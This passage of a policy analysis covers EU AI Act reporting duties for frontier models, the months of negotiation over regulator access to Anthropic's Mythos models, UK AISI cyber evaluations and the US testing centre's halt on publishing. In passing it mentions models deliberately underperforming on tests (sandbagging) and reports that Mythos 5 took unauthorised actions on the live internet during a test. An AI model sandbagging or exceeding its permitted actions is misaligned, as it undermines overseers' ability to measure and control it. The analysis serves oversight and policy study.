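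The report must include all evaluation results that help in understanding the risks and explain how the company ran and scored each test. For each relevant evaluation, the company adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, such as the complete record of an attempted break-in, and the AI Office can ask for more. The company also describes its safeguards, their known limits, and its protection against theft. It attaches any reports by outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

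A company can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, such as a model whose report the Office already has. Any gains the new model makes on simple benchmarks must be small and add no material risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different danger from it. The company makes this comparison itself but has to justify it in the Model Report.

The report is due by the time the company places the model on the market. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, as long as the Office gets an interim report with the reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risks. The Office may therefore receive the test results three weeks after the model's release. This part of the Code doesn't require the Office's approval before release, because the company decides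 whether the risks are acceptable.

### Updates and incidents

A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think the report's justification no longer holds, for instance because new tools have made the model more capable. If it plans to release such a change, it must finish the update first. For its most capable models, it also sends a new version of the report at least every six months, unless nothing has changed or it will release a stronger model within a month.

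Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines, which run from the moment the company learns that its model was involved. The first report is due within two days if the model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model. The company has ten days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends updates at least every four weeks, and it sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

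These rules could give the AI Office its most timely information about a model in use, but they depend on the company noticing an incident and recognising that its model played a part.

### What a company may withhold

The Code's rules on withholding material differ by document. In the Model Report, signatories may redact only what is "required by national security laws to which Signatories are subject". The Code does not limit this to the laws of EU countries, so if American law forbade an American company to disclose a classified test result, the company could remove the result and still comply with the Code.

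The exception applies only when a law requires the redaction. A request from an American official is not enough, and neither is the company's own view that a passage is sensitive or reveals a trade secret. But the company does not have to list what it removed or name the law that required the removal, so an official in Brussels who sees a blacked-out paragraph about a biology test has little means of checking whether American law required it.

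The Code has no such exception for the other documents. A company must give the AI Office its framework unredacted, and it may omit from incident reports only what other EU law requires it to omit. If a model were involved in an attack on a secret American computer system, the company's promise to report to the AI Office could conflict with American law, and the Code provides no way to resolve this.

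A company can avoid some of the difficulty by designing its tests differently. Samwald and colleagues list "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as one method, in which the model works on a harmless task that requires the same skills as the secret one. The result contains nothing classified, so the company can report it in full. But it is weaker evidence, because the AI Office has to trust that the harmless task is about as hard as the dangerous one.

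### Who signed, and what applies to the rest

In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list. Kroet reported about 26 signatories in August 2025, and the Commission does not explain there why the list is now shorter. The safety chapter hardly matters for many of the listed companies because it applies only to the few that make the most advanced models.

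The Act still binds companies that do not sign the code of practice. They must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess, and the Commission expects them to report how they intend to comply. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that these companies lack the legal certainty that signatories get. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicts that they will face more scrutiny and paperwork, including gap analyses, which compare what a company does with what the rules require.

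When Anthropic releases a new frontier model in Europe, the AI Office should receive a Model Report without asking. The Code's deadlines do not apply to Meta, however, so the Office may have to request the technical documentation for a new Meta model and work out for itself what is missing.

### An invented model from threshold to release

Larkfield, a hypothetical Californian company, has signed the Code but has never released a frontier model. On Monday 1 March 2027 it decides to train one called Heron with 3 × 10^25 operations. Training will start on 5 April and take 12 weeks, so Heron will pass the threshold on 3 May. But Larkfield already knows this on 1 March, so its two weeks to notify the Commission start that day.

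| Date in 2027 | Event | What the AI Office knows | What it takes on Larkfield's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | Deadline for the notification | A model above the threshold is coming | The planned amount of computation |
| 12 April | Deadline for confirming the framework; the Office must have it by 19 April | Larkfield's risk tiers and the safeguards for each | That staff will follow the framework |
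| 3 May | Training passes 10^25 operations | Nothing new | The actual amount of computation |
| 28 June | Training ends and the main tests begin | Nothing new, unless it asks | That the tests are thorough |
| 14 September | Release in the EU; deadline for the Model Report | Results, methods, samples and the reasons for release | That the report is complete and the tests were hard enough |
| 5 October | Last date for the full report, if the Office accepts a delay | Whatever the interim report left out | The same as on 14 September |

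For about 21 weeks, from 19 April to 14 September, Larkfield does not have to give the Office any new documents about Heron. During this period the company finds out what the model can do and decides whether to release it. The Office can ask for documentation, but it does not yet know what Larkfield has found, so it may not know what to ask for.

The last deadlines also depend on where Larkfield releases the model, because the Act counts from the moment a model first becomes available on the EU market. If Larkfield offered Heron only to American customers until December, the Model Report would not be due until December, even though the Office had known of the model since March. But using a model only inside the company does not always postpone the duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* indicates that the rules also cover some internal uses, such as processes a company needs to serve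 its customers.

The five samples in the report give only a limited check. Suppose Larkfield ran Heron 50 times against a test network and a fault in the set-up spoiled five of the runs. If the report contains five transcripts drawn at random, the chance that none comes from a spoiled run is about 58%. If the Office asks for 20 transcripts, the chance falls to about 7%. Faults of this sort are common enough to matter, as the international network's third exercise showed. The Office can easily ask for more samples, but it still relies on Larkfield to draw them at random and to report every test it ran.

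Suppose also that on 20 October Larkfield learns that criminals have used Heron to break into a software company. Larkfield must send the AI Office a first report by 25 October, covering what happened, what harm it did and how Larkfield has responded. The analysis of the root cause, including the outputs that helped the attackers, can follow later, so for a few weeks the Office may know that the safeguards failed but not how.

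### Confidentiality without clearances

By October the AI Office holds a description of Heron's weaknesses and of how Larkfield protects it from theft. The confidentiality duties in Article 78 cover everything a company supplies under Articles 53 and 55, including trade secrets. These duties concern data security and professional secrecy, which means that officials may not reveal what they learn in their work. The Code extends the same treatment to the documents that signatories send, and the AI Office can specify a secure channel for the Model Report.

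Under the AI Act, this protection depends on how the Office obtained a document, so a report on a harmless model gets the same protection as one on a dangerous model. Classification, by contrast, is based on the harm that disclosure could do. Neither Article 53 nor Article 55 requires a security clearance to read these reports, so a member of the AI safety unit can study Heron's Model Report in full without a background check by the American government.

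The arrangement suits commercial secrets, which make up most of what a company would want to protect, but it does not help with American state secrets. A duty of confidentiality does not give an official permission under American law to read classified material, so Larkfield would still have to black out such material before sending the report. Companies may also worry about theft, since a foreign intelligence service would want a collection of reports on every frontier model. That worry does not entitle a signatory to redact its report, although it might tempt one to write in more general terms than the Code intends.

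### Whether documents can replace tests

There is a good argument that Model Reports can take the place of the AI Office's own tests for most purposes. A Model Report covers things that no outside test would reveal, such as how the company trained the model, who approved the release and what the company plans next. The company also has resources that the AI Office lacks. The Code treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, and calls for enough computing power and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. A unit of about 40 people could not repeat that work for every risk in every new model, but it could read the reports, compare them and ask for more information where a result looked odd. A company that misleads the Office also risks a fine.

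However, the company chooses the tests, and the choice affects the result. In the joint test of OpenAI's o1, for example, the model outperformed its rivals on the American cyber tasks but not on the British ones. A company that accurately reported only one of these results could still give the wrong impression. Testers may also fail to bring out all of a model's abilities, or the model may deliberately underperform. The Code's term for this deliberate underperformance is sandbagging, and signatories are required to guard against it. It is therefore hard to tell from a low score alone whether the model is weak or the test was inadequate.

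Documents are least useful for judging safeguards. A company can list the attacks it has tried, but not the ones nobody there has thought of. CAISI's staff found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent by attacking the product, and a careful reading of OpenAI's own account would probably not have revealed them.

The Office can therefore rely mainly on documents when checking whether a company followed its own procedures, or when a model is clearly far below a dangerous tier. When a model is close to such a tier, or the case for releasing it depends on its safeguards, the Office needs its own staff or an outside body, rather than the company, to test the model. The Model Report would help the Office decide what to test. But the report may not arrive until the day of release, or three weeks later, so customers may already be using the model when any resulting test begins.

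## Who was allowed to test Mythos, April to September 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The company said the model could find security flaws in software better than most people. Within a week AISI had published results from its own tests. The AI Office had no access to the model. The first EU body to test a Mythos model was ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, which began five months later.

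Anthropic released three Mythos models during this period, and press reports often mix them up. For example, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says AISI received Mythos 5 in April, when the only Mythos model was Mythos Preview. The table shows what each European body could test.

| Model | Release to selected partners | AISI | ENISA | AI Office |
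|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Tested in April and May | No reported access | No access by 6 May, and none reported later |
| Mythos 5 | June | Tested, apparently before release | Testing by 10 September | No reported access |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No access before release | No access | No reported access |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers found them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes an inner circle of 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. By June the total was roughly 200, including the US government, according to The Next Web's *Early users of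 Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.

European authorities had little contact with Anthropic. The Decoder reports that Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies about Mythos, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The BSI learned something about how the model worked but did not get to test it. ENISA declined to comment. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the Code of Practice, but the Commission did not say whether they had discussed Mythos.

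The British government, by contrast, could use its own evidence almost at once. AISI published its results on 13 April, and two days later ministers cited them in the *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). The letter warned that AI models were starting to do work that had previously required rare expertise.

### What AISI found

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. In the first, called capture the flag, the model must find a phrase hidden on a vulnerable system. These tasks have four levels of difficulty. AISI ran each task about five times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run on the two easier levels and 50 million on the two harder ones. On the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

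Capture-the-flag tasks test skills separately, but a real attacker has to combine them. To test this, AISI had built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. It was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding three times, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

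Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack the industrial part.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulated ones had no defenders and lacked many common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI also expected higher scores with more tokens, because the model was still improving when it reached the limit.

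### What a regulator could learn from the report

A regulator without access could learn from the report that the gap between Mythos Preview and the next best model was large enough to justify urgent questions to Anthropic. It could also learn how to design a test for such a model. In the international network's 2025 exercise, doubling the limit of 2.5 million tokens had made almost no difference, but an evaluator who kept that limit for Mythos Preview would probably have missed much of what it could do.

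The success rate is imprecise, because three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. AISI published averages and the range between its best and worst runs, but not the transcripts, so an outside authority could not check why the other seven attempts had failed. One possible cause is a fault in the simulated network, as the 2025 exercise had shown. The report also covers only cyber capabilities, while the AI Office would need to know how well Anthropic's safeguards worked and whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

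The findings also went out of date quickly. In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be chance, but the first version had failed to complete "Cooling Tower" at all. A regulator that had accepted the April report as its own assessment would have had outdated information after a month, and would have depended on AISI to discover this.

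The AI Office seems to have relied on published material of this kind. On 6 May its director, Lucilla Sioli, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, quotes her as adding that "in our analysis of the model" the Office had seen significant capabilities. Without access, that analysis must have rested on documents or other people's tests. AISI's report was an obvious source, though using it would not have amounted to recognition.

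### Whether a restricted release falls under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties for these models begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the Act, told Politico that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not done this with Mythos. The law firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that there was little room to deny that Mythos was a model with systemic risk.

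However, a release to a few partners can count as placing a model on the market. The Act's definition covers any supply for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. It does not require a minimum number of customers or sale to the public. Supplying Mythos Preview to a single bank in Frankfurt for use there could have been enough, while supplying it only to American companies for use in the United States probably would not have been. Whether the Glasswing release counted therefore depends on where the partners used the model, and Anthropic did not name 40 of the first 52 partners.

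Anthropic could also have relied on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but CMS thinks Glasswing probably was not such a test. That reading seems generous to Anthropic, since the partners were looking for flaws in software that people were already using.

Some partners had received the model even earlier. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* quotes a description of a release to "a small set of external customers via a limited research access program". The post is about Anthropic's own safety policy, but either side in an argument about EU law could cite the phrase, because "customers" suggests commercial activity and "research" suggests the exemption.

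Even use inside Anthropic might have counted, since the rules cover internal uses that a company needs to serve its customers in the EU. According to The Decoder, the Commission's guidelines also cover uses that affect the rights of people there. If Anthropic's engineers could not have maintained its European products without Mythos, the Commission could have argued that the rules applied. Occasional help with the code would probably not have been enough.

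The Commission said in April that it was examining how EU law applied. In May Sioli was still talking about what Anthropic should do if it released Mythos to the general public, which suggests that her office did not yet consider the model to be on the market. In October it was still unclear when the Act applies to a model before its release. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports, citing Euronews, that a Commission official thought the Act could apply if a model escaped from a test and affected the EU market. Other experts thought the exemption for testing still applied.

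Whether Mythos Preview was on the EU market in April would have made little difference to the AI Office's access before August. If it was, Anthropic owed the Office a Model Report, because the company had signed the Code of Practice. That would have given the Office documents, but it had no power to demand access to a model until 2 August and had to negotiate until then. In May, Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesperson for digital matters, pointed to that date and said that the Commission would then make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed".

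### The negotiations of May to September

OpenAI made the first offer. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company, wrote to the Commission in May to offer access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding weaknesses in software. According to LaCasse, he presented the offer as a way to help Europe defend its institutions, utilities and infrastructure. Regnier welcomed it, though the Commission had not decided who would use the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* lists ENISA, the AI Office and other parts of the Commission's digital directorate as the candidates.

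By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic. Regnier said these were going well but had not reached the point of discussing access. He avoided a Bloomberg journalist's question about whether the Commission had requested it. Anthropic had also declined an invitation to the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that 30 members of the Parliament from six political groups wrote to Virkkunen in May asking that ENISA be given access.

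Anthropic proposed such access in late May, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The two sides then argued for months about the type and extent of ENISA's access. On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reports that selected partners had been using the model for three months. Anthropic had released a successor nine days earlier, and the Commission confirmed that ENISA would not get it.

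ENISA got access to OpenAI's models much faster. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access about a week later. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express, indicates that ENISA had access to Astra before it received Mythos 5.

### Why the EU had to wait

AISI's record is probably the main reason it could test Mythos Preview in April and the AI Office could not. AISI had been running cyber tests since 2023 and had worked with Anthropic since 2024. According to The Decoder, it has tested at least 16 models and has more than 100 technical staff. The AI Office's only known experience was testing open models in the international network. A company that wanted an outside opinion on a dangerous model within weeks had good reason to go to the team it knew. This is an inference from the circumstances,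 not based on an explanation from Anthropic.

OpenAI made its offer a month later despite the lack of experience. OpenAI and Anthropic were dealing with the same Commission in the same month, under the same US administration, but only OpenAI volunteered access, which is good evidence that the companies had a real choice. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to offer access, since it could present itself as the more cooperative supplier while Anthropic was under pressure. The comparison is imperfect because Washington may have worried more about Mythos than about GPT-5.5-Cyber.

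Reports that Washington opposed access appeared at the start of June. Mint, drawing on CNBC, wrote that the United States was said to oppose sharing Mythos with foreign governments and that Anthropic had told the Commission it needed American permission. Mint does not name a source for either claim. The closest thing to on-the-record confirmation is Regnier's statement to CNBC that the Commission was intensifying its discussions with partners, "including the United States". It is also unclear what rule would have required permission then. American officials may have asked informally, or Anthropic may have wanted the delay itself and blamed Washington for it.

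American opposition is a poor explanation for the EU's wait in April, because AISI, which is also part of a foreign government, was testing the model at the time. American opposition explains the wait in the summer better. On 12 June the US government suspended all foreign access to Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and Bloomberg reported that American restrictions made the talks over ENISA more difficult. The talks had already begun by then, so the restrictions did not cause the EU's wait, though they may have prolonged it.

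There is less evidence that Anthropic feared a leak. A Politico journalist asked in May how the Commission would stop a powerful model from ending up in the wrong hands, and Regnier promised only to take the necessary precautions. The worry is reasonable, especially if ENISA wanted a version with fewer safeguards, and it could explain some of the argument over the type of access. But Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, so a European agency using the same version under the same conditions would not have added much risk.

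### Why AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, despite AISI's good testing record. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' finding that comparable American organisations did have access and that this was the first time a company had kept a major model from AISI before launch.

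AISI had not become less capable. A minister told the House of Lords in June that it had been one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and Fable, the version of the model with stronger safeguards for general use (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In August AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI.

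The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the Financial Times report in Parliament on 9 September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep the country safer, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, before its release.

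Officials were more worried in private. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times article, quotes an unnamed government source as saying that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. It adds that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the newest models would affect Britain. The assessment was reported in August.

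Anthropic declined to explain its decision. Some officials in London suspected that the US government had asked the company to leave AISI out, but the Financial Times' source could not confirm this. Anthropic's public statements give the suspicion some support. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* reports that Anthropic said every organisation with access to Mythos 5.1 was in the United States. Anthropic also said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, which suggests that the government had some say in the matter. AISI later wrote that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had the model, so the decision was not aimed at AISI in particular.

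A further report on 24 September cited unnamed sources who had told Politico that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give their latest models to AISI until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. One of the sources, a senior US official, defended the request, saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

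If the official was right, the policy would have covered both Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, yet AISI tested Astra before release. Both could be true if American testers finished with Astra early enough for AISI to have its turn. Politico describes the request as being about who tests first, not as a permanent bar on the British. AISI's later access fits this reading. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list the others, and The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* does not report any change in AISI's access to Mythos 5.1. Asked about future access, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

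If the US government wants to test models first, that would also hurt the EU, but it would not be a response to the AI Act, since Britain has no comparable law for frontier models. The lawyer Preston Byrne gave his opinion on social media that British regulation of online speech was to blame, but no official has given this as a reason. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy institute, has a more plausible explanation. He argues that the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, which would give it a reason to restrict access for both allies and regulators.

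Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent tests compulsory, because an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". The AI Office has had compulsory powers since August, but they might not have helped with Mythos 5.1. Anthropic supplies that model only to organisations in the United States, so it is probably not on the EU market, and the company could argue that the Office had no right to demand access.

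### Whether ENISA's results reach the AI Office

There is no public evidence that ENISA passes its results to the AI Office. Regnier announced for the Commission that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, but the published statement does not mention the Office or any arrangement for sharing results. ENISA's agreement with Anthropic probably determines whether it may hand over test records from Mythos 5, and neither side has published the terms.

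ENISA's access looks voluntary, much like AISI's. The Commission attributed it to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not say whether its new powers or the political pressure had made a difference. Clubic describes the access as one of the first practical uses of Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article sets out what companies must do and does not give ENISA a right to test their models. If Clubic were correct, the results would naturally be part of the Office's supervision of Anthropic.

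ENISA has not published test results that the AI Office could use instead. Its 2026 assessment of EU cybersecurity appeared in November, and Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports that the assessment treats Mythos as a substantial advance. But its threat level covers the two years to July 2026, before ENISA received Mythos 5, and ENISA was still working out how to include the effects of AI.

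ENISA and the AI Office also need different things from a test. ENISA might use Mythos 5 to look for flaws in software that European hospitals depend on, and a list of those flaws would help the hospitals repair them. The AI Office has to decide whether Anthropic assessed the model's risks properly and whether its safeguards are adequate. To decide this, it would need to know how ENISA set up the model, which protections were active and what happened in the failed attempts.

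The AI Office's best source on Mythos 5.1 may therefore be Anthropic's Model Report on a different product, Fable 5.1. Dünya reports that Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers more widely, uses the same underlying model with stricter protections for cyber and biology. If Anthropic sells Fable 5.1 in the EU, it must give the Office a Model Report on that product. The Code calls for tests on a version with as few safeguards as possible, so the report should describe much of what Mythos 5.1 can do, although the Office would still be relying on Anthropic's own tests.

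## The US testing centre stops publishing its results

CAISI was still publishing assessments when AISI reported on Mythos Preview in April 2026. By 9 June, Trump administration officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop. A week earlier, the president had signed an executive order that gave the NSA a leading role in a new, classified testing process.

### The order of 2 June and the memorandum of 5 June

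Most of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, is about protecting American computer systems from AI-assisted attacks. The order's third section, on frontier models, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials.

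The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which a company can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The company can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with the government. The order rules out using any of this as a compulsory licence.

CAISI does not appear in the order. Its closest link to the order is a requirement that the lead agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. That requirement was added late, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm. A May draft did not include it and would have given the government up to 90 days with a model.

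The order allows the agencies to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate" but does not mention foreign governments. Under the 30-day provision, AISI would have to wait until American testers have had their turn if a company counts it as one of the other trusted partners. The White House's cyber office reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI for roughly this arrangement in September. Because the framework is voluntary, it might explain such a request but would not make it binding.

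The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, governs how the armed forces and intelligence agencies buy, test and use AI. Trump addressed it to 15 officials, not including the Commerce Secretary. It gives the defence secretary, acting through the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to produce standard methods for testing AI in national security work. They must submit them to Kratsios and Cairncross at the White House for review before any publication. The memorandum gives no task to NIST or CAISI.

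In the memorandum, Trump told the Director of National Intelligence to prioritise studying foreign AI, including "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American security or competitiveness. The memorandum does not mention the EU, but an official who already regards the AI Act as a threat to American companies could apply that phrase to the Act.

Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two directives as a turn towards caution by an administration that had at first placed few restrictions on AI companies. Neither directive formally removes any of CAISI's responsibilities. Its 2025 mandate covered unclassified evaluations, so it could have kept publishing those while the NSA ran classified ones.

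### The instruction to stop

Neither text requires CAISI to stop publishing. The instruction to do so became known through *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. People familiar with the matter said that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order, but that it would continue testing models internally. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, neither confirmed nor denied this. She said that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and praised Cairncross's work.

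The order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August. The halt may have been meant to last only until then, but in November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing.

The same unnamed people said White House officials had also made CAISI take down its announcement of the May testing agreements. The removal is easier to confirm than the White House's role, because the announcement was missing from CAISI's news list on the NIST website by 4 June. According to Transformer, the Commerce Department gave no explanation.

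The halt may have resulted partly from a bureaucratic contest over who controls testing. The Journal's sources said some officials were upset at Cairncross's growing influence and thought the order had given a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI had meanwhile been telling the administration that CAISI should keep its powers. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI, worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency would slow down new models.

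### A published assessment: DeepSeek V4 Pro

An assessment from five weeks earlier is an example of what the centre used to publish. In April CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and published the results on 1 May. DeepSeek's own figures put the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. CAISI found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

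CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and ran the model on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. It checked this set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. It had also committed to the benchmarks in advance, so that it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The table shows five of the nine.

| Benchmark | Are the tasks public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
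|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond: science questions | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond: cyber challenges | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private: abstract puzzles | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

CAISI combined the scores by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In CAISI's version, the students are models and the questions are tasks. A model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)), so it has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability.

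CAISI scores models on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each plus or minus 28 points. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

A regulator in Brussels could use this report to check CAISI's results by downloading the model, running the public tasks and comparing the scores. It could also see where the results are weaker. CAISI's verdict differs from DeepSeek's largely because of the last three benchmarks in the table, and outsiders cannot obtain the tasks for two of them. The cyber score is partly an estimate, since CAISI inferred it from a subset of the tasks. The regulator might also suspect bias, because CAISI's mandate includes promoting American AI, but it could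 judge whether choosing the benchmarks in advance was enough to guard against that. Such a report is particularly useful to the AI Office in DeepSeek's case, because DeepSeek has not signed the Code of Practice and so has not promised the Office a Model Report.

### The exceptions of July

CAISI still published at least one report after June. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on another Chinese model, is dated 8 July but cites Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so it probably came out later than the date on its cover. CAISI judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December.

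The report's appendix is more interesting for a European regulator because it includes scores for American models with their external filters switched off. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 41% and Opus 4.8 38%. The AI Office had been unable to get access to Mythos Preview, but CAISI included results for it in this report about a Chinese competitor.

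*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared later that month. It reports a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. A comparison group of "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes did not name the models in that group, so a regulator could not use the figure in a decision about any one company.

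Publication also lets outsiders notice inconsistencies and ask about them. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one. The joint report does not explain the difference.

Both July reports were about Chinese models, which suggests that the halt applied mainly to American ones. An obvious reason for the exception is that the administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models, as NIST noted when it released an earlier DeepSeek report. CAISI had also published little detail about its tests of American models since the two joint reports of 2024, so the halt made less difference than it might seem.

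CAISI did stop publishing some findings on Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained to Commerce Secretary Lutnick that CAISI no longer published results on propaganda and censorship, although the Action Plan calls for them. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either. Security seems unlikely to explain the omission.

### Directors, Congress and the White House

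CAISI had no settled leadership during these months. According to the Journal's report, some officials attributed Collin Burns's removal in April to the White House's feud with Anthropic, his former employer. On 20 July, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that his successor, Chris Fall, had resigned (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who took over as acting director, had joined NIST only three weeks earlier. Quartz (2026) reported that the department gave no reason for Fall's departure and expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but CAISI still did not have one in November. Khanna's letter, citing press coverage, describes Fall as another director whom the White House had ousted, but the department has confirmed only that he resigned.

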